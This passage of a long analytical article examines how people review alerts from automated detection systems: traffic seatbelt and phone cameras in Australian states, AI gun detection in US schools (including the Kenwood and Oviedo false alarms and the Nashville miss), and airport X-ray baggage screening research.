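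The agency would presumably raise the threshold to avoid this, and would then miss more offences. It could also automate only the clearest cases and keep people for the rest. Phone offences might suit automation better than seatbelt offences, because 88 percent of the state's camera-detected seatbelt fines are for wearing the belt incorrectly, which is often a matter of judgement. But a defence lawyer told Collis that recent clients' "phones" had included wallets, glasses cases and battery packs. Any such plan needs published error rates first, and New South Wales has not released even the rejection rate for phone cases.

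### More review in Victoria

Victoria's programme has more stages of human review than Queensland's. One of the contractor's staff first checks each flagged image, and a team leader confirms that the camera was set up correctly. Two more staff then judge the image independently, and a team leader decides if they disagree. Doubtful cases go to Victoria Police, who make the final decision on every fine.

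From July 2023 to September 2025, the cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles. Of every 1,000, the software flagged 147 for human review, the contractor passed 7 to the police, and the police issued fines for 6. As in Queensland, the contractor passed on about 5 percent of the flagged cases, and about 4 percent of the flagged cases ended in a fine. The police approved roughly 86 percent of the cases they received, though the true figure could be anywhere from 80 to 92 percent because the audit rounded its numbers.

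The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded that this process works as intended and reduces the risk of wrong fines. The design supports that view, particularly the independent judgements. Police also have an incentive to be careful, because they bear the cost when a driver goes to court. But the audit gives no error rate for the finished fines. It also found that the department does not verify some of the contractor's self-reported performance data, and that for a time the department could not be sure which version of the software was running.

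Victoria fines far more drivers per vehicle checked than New South Wales. In 2025 the New South Wales cameras caught about one vehicle in 1,300 for seatbelt offences and one in 1,200 for phone offences, a state official told Shepparton News. The combined rate is about 1.6 per 1,000, just over a quarter of Victoria's. Drivers in New South Wales may behave better after years of phone cameras, since the phone offence rate there was once as high as one in 400. Victoria may also place its cameras where offences are more common. Or the New South Wales software may discard more real offences, which could only be confirmed by checking a sample of discarded images.

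### Errors that no photograph shows

Even after a reviewer confirms that a driver's seatbelt was off, the state can impose the wrong penalty. Queensland doubles the demerit points for a second seatbelt offence within a year. In 2023 the state admitted that it had wrongly doubled the points of nearly 2,000 people, some of whom lost their licences. The error was in the rules applied to drivers' records after the image review, so checking the photographs again would not have found it.

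To catch such errors, the state would have to check final penalties as well as images. Staff could recalculate the penalties by hand for a random sample of notices, or test the system with made-up driver records whenever the rules change.

Western Australia, which uses similar cameras, withdrew more than 2,000 wrongly issued fines out of about 53,000, or roughly 4 percent, according to WhichCar. WhichCar doesn't give the cause, so we can't treat this figure as the error rate of the people checking images. Still, a noticeable share of fines can be wrong even when people review the images first.

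### Why these reviewers can take their time

Traffic-camera images can be reviewed in stages because a photograph of a driver holding a phone is equally good evidence a week later. A dispatcher handling a possible cardiac arrest has far less time, since the patient may die because of a one-minute delay. Victoria's contractor has ten business days to send verified images to the police, which is enough time to get a second opinion and send unclear cases to a supervisor.

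Loose deadlines also make review cheaper, because a camera programme can let images queue on a busy day and clear them on a quiet one instead of keeping spare staff as an emergency centre must. Mistakes are easier to undo too, because the state can withdraw a fine, but a driver who pays without looking closely at the photograph won't ask for a withdrawal.

Delay still has a drawback, because a driver who unknowingly wears a seatbelt incorrectly may repeat the offence several times before the first letter arrives. In Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 1407* (2022), a member asked how many notices for incorrectly worn seatbelts had gone out within seven days.

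The first phase of an independent evaluation in Victoria found that the cameras catch offences on a large scale but change individual offenders' behaviour less than a fine from an officer or a court appearance does. The state also does not know whether the cameras have reduced deaths or injuries, because it collected no suitable baseline data before they started. The evaluators suggested combining the cameras with highway patrols. A police force that used the cameras to justify cutting patrols could issue many more fines and still deter fewer offenders from reoffending.

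## Gun detection in schools and a cancellation that the principal missed

Someone who sees a possible gun in a school has a minute or two to act, while reviewers of traffic-camera photographs can take days over a doubtful case. Some American school districts use software that searches footage from their ordinary security cameras for guns and sends pictures to human reviewers, who decide whether to call the police. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers correctly decided within two minutes that a student was not holding a gun. Armed officers came anyway because the principal had missed the cancellation and reported the alert separately.

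### From the camera to the people who can call the police

Baltimore County's software comes from Omnilert, a Virginia company that says more than 600 schools use its technology. The software examines images from existing cameras for people and nearby objects, and scores how likely an object is to be a gun. If the score passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it to the district, as Matthews explains in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026).

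According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department then do a second human check. They either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, which ends the matter. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

The software covers all 165 of the county's schools. The state's education inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, while the district says "over 7,000". If one guard could follow 20 screens, watching 9,500 cameras would take 475 guards at any moment, and their attention would soon fade. The county allocates $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, or about $3,400 per school, which is far less than a guard's salary. This is the main attraction for a district that can't hire more guards.

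### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the Kenwood incident after receiving several complaints about the software. Its November 2025 report, as The Baltimore Banner recounts it, fills many of the gaps in the district's published timeline.

| Time on 20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
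| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with friends for a ride home from football practice and had been eating Doritos. Police detained the group at gunpoint and handcuffed Allen, according to the advocacy group Public Justice (2025). They found no gun. Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026, alleging that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

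The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, so there was plenty of time to stop the response. If the gun had been real, the principal's report would not have been much help, because it came 13 minutes after the alert.

Omnilert's reviewers had seen the same image and forwarded it, so only the district's check caught the mistake. The company says its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and passed it on for human review. This reasonably defends the alert, since the second check exists to settle doubtful images, but it doesn't address what happened after the cancellation.

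### How the cancellation got lost

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused the video to enlarge the student's hand. The inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that officers had cleared the school grounds.

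According to the students' lawyers in *Omnilert* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert. A screenshot can't show whether an alert was cancelled later. A police representative had helped cancel the alert, and ten people in the police department had received it, but the first officer went to Kenwood responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

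The lawsuit also accuses school officials of using the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as Griffith reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (2026). The district did have a protocol, and its safety staff followed it, but it relied on everyone else who received the alert to leave the decision to those staff.

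Sending every alert to many people makes an eventual mistake likely, even if they are careful. Suppose the safety department cancels 3,000 alerts that also went to five school employees each. If an employee misses the cancellation and contacts the police once in every 10,000 opportunities, the district can expect 1.5 unnecessary police responses, compared with 0.6 if each alert goes to two employees. The real number of alerts is in the thousands, so one incident like Kenwood's in two years could happen without unusually careless staff.

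Fewer recipients would also mean fewer ignored alerts. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, an investigation found that frequent notifications from a different emergency system had desensitised staff (Bruggeman, *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff*, 2022). But someone inside the building needs to know about a possible gun quickly, to lock doors or keep students away, so alerts can't go only to the central office.

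The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. Under the recommendations, senior staff and police would also train together on the protocol twice a year. Investigators had heard that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training.

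The district said the report confirmed its own account and agreed to adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained administrators and its police partners in November, and reminded resource officers how to handle alerts after school hours. These changes are sensible, but most depend on people remembering the procedure during what they believe is an emergency. Using the app would help more if the app displayed a cancellation over the video, where someone enlarging the picture would see it. Even then, an officer could still act on an old screenshot.

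### What "fewer than 1 percent" means

The inspector general found that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required notifying the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, therefore, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

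Queensland's traffic-camera contractor rejects a similar share of what its software flags, but officials then approve 83 percent of the cases that remain. Part of the difference is that guns in schools are far rarer than missing seatbelts, and most alerts for rare targets are false. Omnilert's reviewers also have good reason to forward a doubtful image, because rejecting an image of a real gun could lead to deaths. The district therefore does most of the work of rejecting alerts that look plausible.

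The same finding doesn't prove that more than 99 percent of alerts were false, although the students cite it as proof in their lawsuit. Matthews points out that some alerts concerned replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. A school would want to know about a realistic replica even if it didn't need the police. The published figures don't show how many alerts involved a real gun, so nobody can calculate the system's precision from them.

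The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave a 90 percent probability that there was a gun at Kenwood. If such scores were true probabilities, nine in ten alerts with that score would show a gun. That is hard to reconcile with fewer than one alert in 100 needing the police, unless very few alerts score that high. The score probably measures how much an object looks like a gun, without accounting for how rare guns are in schools. A principal or police officer who sees "90 percent" could easily mistake it for the chance that a student is armed.

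### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, a system made by ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. He was wearing camouflage and holding a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to a police report that WKMG obtained for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025). According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, and the school went into lockdown.

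In this case, the human check failed. The image was hard to judge, and a remote reviewer could not know who was in band class that day. Somebody at the school might have recognised the boy or the instrument at once, which is a reason to have a local check like Baltimore County's before police set out.

In Oviedo, someone found the error only after police were inside the school, but told the dispatchers, who told the officer. According to Zalaznick, in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, the officer had by then searched classrooms without finding the person or hearing any commotion, and the dispatchers said that a closer look at the image suggested a band instrument. At Kenwood, staff found the error 17 minutes before police arrived, but this did not stop the officers from coming.

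### A pistol the software missed in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was running on the school's cameras but did not detect his pistol, as a district spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). The district had agreed to pay $1 million for two years of the service.

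The district and Omnilert give different explanations for why the system did not detect the gun. District officials told Musa, a CNN reporter, that the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said in Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* that the gun was not visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized". A student who survived the shooting has since sued. In response, Omnilert blames the district's choice of cameras and says that one of them did flag police officers' drawn guns soon after the shooting, according to WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*.

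Officers with their guns drawn are about the easiest case to detect, so those alerts show that the system was switched on but not how well it detects a student's pistol. For the school it was still a miss, even though Fraser may be right that the software had nothing to recognise. Human reviewers could not have corrected it, because they see only what the software flags.

Nashville has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added another gun-detection system. Extra cameras should help if the gun was too far from a camera to be detected, but they will do little to detect a gun that stays hidden until seconds before the first shot. They will also produce more false alerts, and so more cancellations that have to reach everyone.

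### Connecting the check to the dispatcher

Anyone who sees a gun directly should call 911 immediately, whether or not the software has flagged it. Someone who has seen only the alert should check with the safety department first, because it has the same picture and more practice at judging it. The district now tells administrators with concerns to contact its executive director of school safety or its executive director of schools. This works only if one of them answers, even at seven in the evening. A principal who gets no answer within a minute or so should be free to call the police and say that the report is based on an unconfirmed alert.

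The most useful change would be to give police dispatchers the current status of every alert. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends recording cancellations automatically in the dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. Dispatchers would then catch a mistaken report however it arrives, provided the caller mentions the alert or the dispatcher can match the report to the alert by place and time.

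A dispatcher can check an alert after sending officers, as long as the check finishes before they confront anyone. This allows more time than checking before dispatch, which could also delay officers if the gun is real. At Kenwood, police took six minutes to arrive after the principal's report, so a dispatcher could have sent them immediately, looked up the alert while they drove and called them back.

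A cancellation can also be wrong, so there has to be a way to reopen an alert. The lawyers suggest requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. Needing several people to agree seems too strict when a student may be armed. It might be safer to let one trained reviewer reopen the alert and have the dispatcher tell officers that staff disagree about the image.

The lawyers also want officers to know when a report began with an AI alert. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the complaint, one officer told the students "it's the Omnilert", but only after the search. Knowing the source in advance might have made the officers more cautious about drawing their guns. It could also make officers too relaxed about a real gun if they learn that AI alerts are usually false. Dispatchers should therefore also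 pass on the result of the check, since an alert that safety staff have validated is much more likely to be correct than one nobody has reviewed.

A district's safety department could warn police dispatchers, then send principals test alerts, cancel them and count how many principals notice the cancellation. If all 165 principals took part twice and none missed a cancellation, the true miss rate would probably be below 1 percent. It could be higher with real alerts, because people may pay more attention if they suspect a test.

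### Missing accuracy tests and the dispute over bias

No independent test of Omnilert's or ZeroEyes' accuracy seems to be public. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that a detection system in one district identified six real firearms. This is some evidence that such systems can work, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from it without knowing how many guns passed the cameras.

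Maryland is conducting a two-year study of weapon detection in its public middle and high schools. The first year was spent mainly on documenting which systems schools use, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). The published reports will leave out information about individual schools and school systems, so parents in Baltimore County may not learn how well their schools' detection system performs.

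Without testing, the dispute over racial bias also remains unresolved. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes race played a part. The inspector general had received complaints that the software targets students of colour more than others, but concluded that it "did not show any bias" because the software analyses moving objects, not race or gender. The report attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, while Omnilert's spokesperson cited the lighting on the bag.

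The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule out bias. Software can make more mistakes about some groups even without any information about race, for example if it is worse at distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand in poor light. One alert isn't enough evidence to tell whether this happens, but testers could film volunteers with different skin tones holding the same phones, snack bags and replica guns under the same cameras, and compare the error rates.

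Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if Allen and his teammates had been white. The district can't answer that by testing the software, but it could compare how its staff and the police handled similar alerts about students of different races. To do so, it would need to record who acted on each alert, including anyone who contacted the police after it was cancelled.

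## Airport baggage screening and the problem of rare targets

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide which ones a colleague should open. Their errors are much better documented than those of police or school staff who check a machine's alerts, because airports regularly send testers through with hidden weapons and record the results. At one European airport, screeners without explosives-detection software found 79 percent of the items in such tests. Screeners miss some threats simply because real ones are so rare. Software that marks suspected explosives helps, and experiments suggest it helps most when screeners can't dismiss its alerts.

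### One gun for every 190,000 passengers

A screener typically has 15 or 20 seconds to judge a bag. A threat could be a gun, a knife or the parts of a bomb, and it may lie at any angle, half hidden behind a laptop. If something looks wrong, a second officer opens the bag or tests it for traces of explosive.

US screeners checked more than 804 million passengers in the 2018 fiscal year, according to GAO (2020), and in 2018 they found 4,239 firearms in carry-on bags. That is about one gun for every 190,000 passengers. If each passenger had one bag, a screener who checked seven bags a minute for three hours a day would find a gun about once every 150 working days. Screeners must have missed some guns, but even if they missed half, only about one passenger in 95,000 was carrying one, and bombs are far rarer than guns.

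Airports therefore have to judge screeners by how well they find test items rather than real threats. US screeners missed 13 percent of test items in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987, according to a government report reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2001). Regulators have treated the results as sensitive since 1997, but some have become public. In the 2010s, IFSEC Global reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives through US checkpoints more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent two years earlier. Those tests covered whole checkpoints, so some of the failures may have happened somewhere other than the X-ray screen.

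### What rarity does to a search

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search artificial baggage images for targets. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts.

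Trained people show the same effect. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US screeners as part of their final assessment. The trainees first searched three sets of simulated bags in which at most 5 percent held a threat. In the fourth set, half the bags held a threat and the trainees got feedback on their answers. They detected threats better in that set than in the first three, and when threats were rare again in a fifth set, they still did better than at the start.

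People may be much worse at detecting items that are too rare to study easily in a laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million searches in Airport Scanner, a mobile game. Players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The players are not professionals, and rarity may not explain the whole difference because very rare items are also unfamiliar.

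People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, and eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that they look directly at fewer objects in each image. They also want stronger evidence before they call something a threat.

The second change is reasonable for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. Let p be the share of bags that contain a threat, F the cost of a needless search and M the cost of a missed threat. A screener should send a bag for a search if what they see is at least k times as likely in a bag with a threat as in a bag without one, where:

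k = (1 − p)/p × F/M

If both errors are equally bad, k is 1 when half the bags contain a threat and 99 when 1 percent do. But if missing a threat is 1,000 times as bad as a needless search, k at 1 percent is only about 0.1, so the screener should send the bag to be searched even if the image looks somewhat more like a harmless bag than a threat. Screeners who consider only how rare threats are will be far too reluctant to report one.

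The opposite happens when targets are very common. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a summary of experiments by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98 percent of simulated bags contained a target. Volunteers raised more false alarms but did not answer "target" any faster.

Researchers have found few remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets improved only when people were given short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. An airport might well accept more false alarms, since a missed threat does far more harm than a needless search.

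### Fake threats in real bags

Many airports use a milder version of this remedy, called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. If the screener reports the fake item, the system immediately reveals that it was a test, and the screener checks the bag again without it. The system also tells screeners when they miss one. Projection makes threats appear more common, gives screeners feedback that real work almost never provides, and counts their misses.

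*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence that the counts are useful. They analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport from 2015 to 2019, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people hid real prohibited items in bags. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real items. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's projection score raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half.

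The projected threats were easier than the real test items, so a screener who finds 90 percent of them should not expect to find 90 percent of real threats. Detection also depended heavily on how well the testers hid an item. According to the researchers' model, a screener with an average projection score would find a gun in about 82 percent of the simplest tests but only 35 percent of the most complex ones. The overall figure of 79 percent therefore depends as much on the mix of tests as on the screeners.

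Fairly scoring individual screeners also takes a lot of data. If a screener finds 80 of 100 projected threats, the true rate could be anywhere from 72 to 88 percent. For decisions that affect a person's job, statisticians recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9, where 1 means scores reflect only real differences between people. Reaching 0.9 took an average of 481 projected threats per screener, but screeners saw only about 345 in six months. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on these scores, even though scores from a six-month period depend partly on luck.

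Projection has other weaknesses:

- Screeners considered about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*
- Screeners may come to recognise images they have seen before, which raises their scores without making them better at finding real threats.
- When the system reports that a suspicious bag contains no fake item, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Covert tests help to prevent this habit.
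- The airport's data did not include a usable false alert rate, because screeners also reject bags for large bottles of liquid and similar breaches. A screener could raise their score by simply sending more bags for a search.

Projected threats are still rare, appearing in 2.9 percent of bags at this airport. That is far more often than real guns appear, but within the range where the newly trained US screeners did worse. Projection probably reduces the effect of rarity without eliminating it. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

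### When screeners can overrule the explosives software

Explosives-detection software draws a frame around any part of a bag that might contain explosive. Recent machines that take X-rays from several angles detect 75 to 90 percent of explosives and raise false alerts on 6 to 20 percent of bags. Newer scanners that use computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image, could bring false alerts below 5 percent. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (2026), disguised bombs are still much harder for software to detect than guns or knives, because the bombs vary so much and can look like ordinary electronics.

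When software flags a bag, an airport can let the screener dismiss the alert after looking at the image, or it can send every flagged bag straight to a physical search. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues compared both arrangements with screening without the software in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018). Detection was best when every alert led to a search, though there were slightly more false alerts. Screeners with less than a year's experience gained a lot from the software, which matters to an employer with many recruits.

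Screeners do worse when they can decide whether to act on an alert, because they sometimes dismiss correct ones. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested software that raised false alerts on 20 percent of harmless bags, so only 30 percent of its alerts were correct. Screeners ignored about half of the correct alerts on difficult targets. The researchers recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alerts when fewer than half are correct.

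At a real checkpoint, the share of correct alerts is bound to be far lower. Suppose one bag in a million contains a bomb, and the software detects 75 percent of bombs and raises false alerts on 7 percent of other bags. Only about one alert in 93,000 would be correct. Projected bombs can raise that share only if the software also marks them. Screeners at work may therefore trust the software even less than those in the experiments did.

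Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, give the clearest figures for screeners working with software. They analysed results from 99 professional screeners who each judged 534 realistic images, 12 percent of which contained a bomb. The screeners could dismiss the simulated software's alerts. The experiment did not test screeners without software, so the table uses the covert tests for comparison.

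| Who searched | What they searched for | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone, in covert tests | Guns, bombs, knives and other items | 79% |
| Software alone, in the 2025 experiment | Bombs | 75% |
| Screeners with that software | Bombs | 90–93% |

The first row comes from a working airport where threats are much rarer, so the table doesn't show how much the software improved detection. It does show that the screeners helped a lot. The software alone missed 25 percent of the bombs, while the software and screeners together missed at most 10 percent. The screeners must therefore have found at least 60 percent of the bombs the software missed, and more if they also dismissed some of its correct alerts. An airport that stopped having people look at the images would miss those bombs.

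The software also distracted screeners from other threats. When a bag contained a knife but the software marked a harmless object in it, screeners detected the knife about 8 percentage points less often in the groups that saw these alerts than in the group that didn't. Huegli and colleagues expect the effect to be larger at work, where threats are rarer. They recommend that screeners send every bag with an alert for a search and still check the image for anything else.

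This is a good rule where false alerts are rare enough. If a search takes three minutes, false alerts from 1,000 bags would require 3.5 hours of searching at a rate of 7 percent and 10 hours at 20 percent. Huegli and colleagues think that rates of 5 percent or less should not require extra staff. The rule also leaves very little for the machine to decide, because a person still opens the bag, and a false alert delays the passenger by a few minutes.

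Adrian Schwaninger, a Swiss psychologist, co-wrote most of these recent screening studies and works at the centre that supplied the images and simulator for the 2025 experiment. Replication by an unconnected group would strengthen the findings.

### How long a screener can keep looking

European rules require screeners to take a ten-minute break or change tasks after 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images. This limit probably comes from laboratory research on the vigilance decrement, not from studies of baggage screening. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the limit could be longer. For four months at an international airport, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others worked for about 20 minutes.

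Screeners with longer sessions found a steady share of projected threats when the workload was low or average. The share fell over time only when they had many images to check per minute, and they also began to decide faster. The researchers suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. That is reasonable, but the screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the later minutes came disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. Results might be worse if everyone had to work for an hour.

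An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues describe, also found that detection declined only under a high workload. When screeners checked more than 5.4 images a minute, they found 94 percent of projected threats at first, 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30. But in the four-month study, screeners with longer sessions maintained their detection rate at their average workload of about seven images a minute, so an airport would need to find its own limit.

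Longer sessions save the most staff where screeners have no other useful work to do between sessions. If screeners take a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, keeping one screen continuously staffed takes 1.5 people. If they take the same break after every 40 minutes, it takes 1.25 people, a sixth fewer.

### Ten lanes with seven screeners

Airports can also save staff by sending images from all lanes to a shared pool of screeners, who may sit in a quiet room away from passengers. Suppose each of ten lanes produces 3.6 images a minute, and each image takes ten seconds to check. With one screener per lane, the queueing formula gives a mean wait of 15 seconds per image. Seven screeners sharing all the images would cut the wait to about 6 seconds, for the same reason that a shared pool of call-takers answers sooner.

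Images arrive more regularly than the formula assumes, so the real saving is probably smaller. Each screener would also check 5.1 images a minute instead of 3.6, and a high workload makes detection fall over time. An airport that pools its screeners should watch their detection rates before it cuts posts.

The quiet room itself seems to help slightly. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) compared results for 642,035 projected threats shown to 1,482 screeners who worked both at checkpoints and remotely. The screeners missed 13 percent of the threats at the checkpoint and 1.14 percentage points fewer in the remote room, a reduction of almost 9 percent. When they missed a threat, they had also spent about 0.6 seconds longer on the image in the remote room than at the checkpoint, which suggests that they searched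 more patiently without a queue. If they are equally patient with harmless bags, throughput will fall a little.

Differences between screeners were much larger. In the study's model, a screener one standard deviation below average finds about 80 percent of projected threats, while one the same distance above finds 92 percent. Better selection and training would therefore probably improve detection more than a new room.

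Most of this field evidence comes from two-dimensional images. *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search* describes how airports are now moving to three-dimensional CT images that screeners can rotate. Airports will therefore need to measure working speeds and safe session lengths again.

### Why police can copy only some of this

Guards who watch live cameras also miss rare events. In a simulation of multi-camera surveillance reported in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants missed about 45 percent of threats when only two appeared in two hours. The cause may differ from that in baggage screening, because a bag image stays on the screen until the screener moves on, while a live scene keeps changing. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses in moving displays to how strongly an item must stand out before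 people respond to it, rather than to giving up early. Telling guards to search for longer is therefore unlikely to help much.

People who review still images from an alert do work closer to a screener's. Baltimore County's school safety staff almost never see an alert that needs the police, so they are more likely to dismiss a real gun. Metropolitan Police officers are more likely to accept a wrong match because nearly all their facial recognition alerts are correct, like the volunteers who searched bags when 98 percent held a target.

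Planted tests would suit both groups, as well as traffic-camera reviewers. For gun alerts, the system would have to reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides, before anyone calls the police, because a test that reached a principal's phone could bring armed officers to a school. Managers should also avoid planting tests when reviewers have a real alert waiting.

The airports' practice of physically checking every alert is harder to copy. The bag stays beside the conveyor belt, and a needless search takes a few minutes. Chicago had a similar rule for gunshot sensors, but each check took several officers away from other callers. Police could follow the airports' example more easily where the first check needs no officer, for instance by sending a drone to every gunshot alert. However, an officer who opens a bag can usually tell what is in it, while a drone may find an empty street even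 after a shooting.
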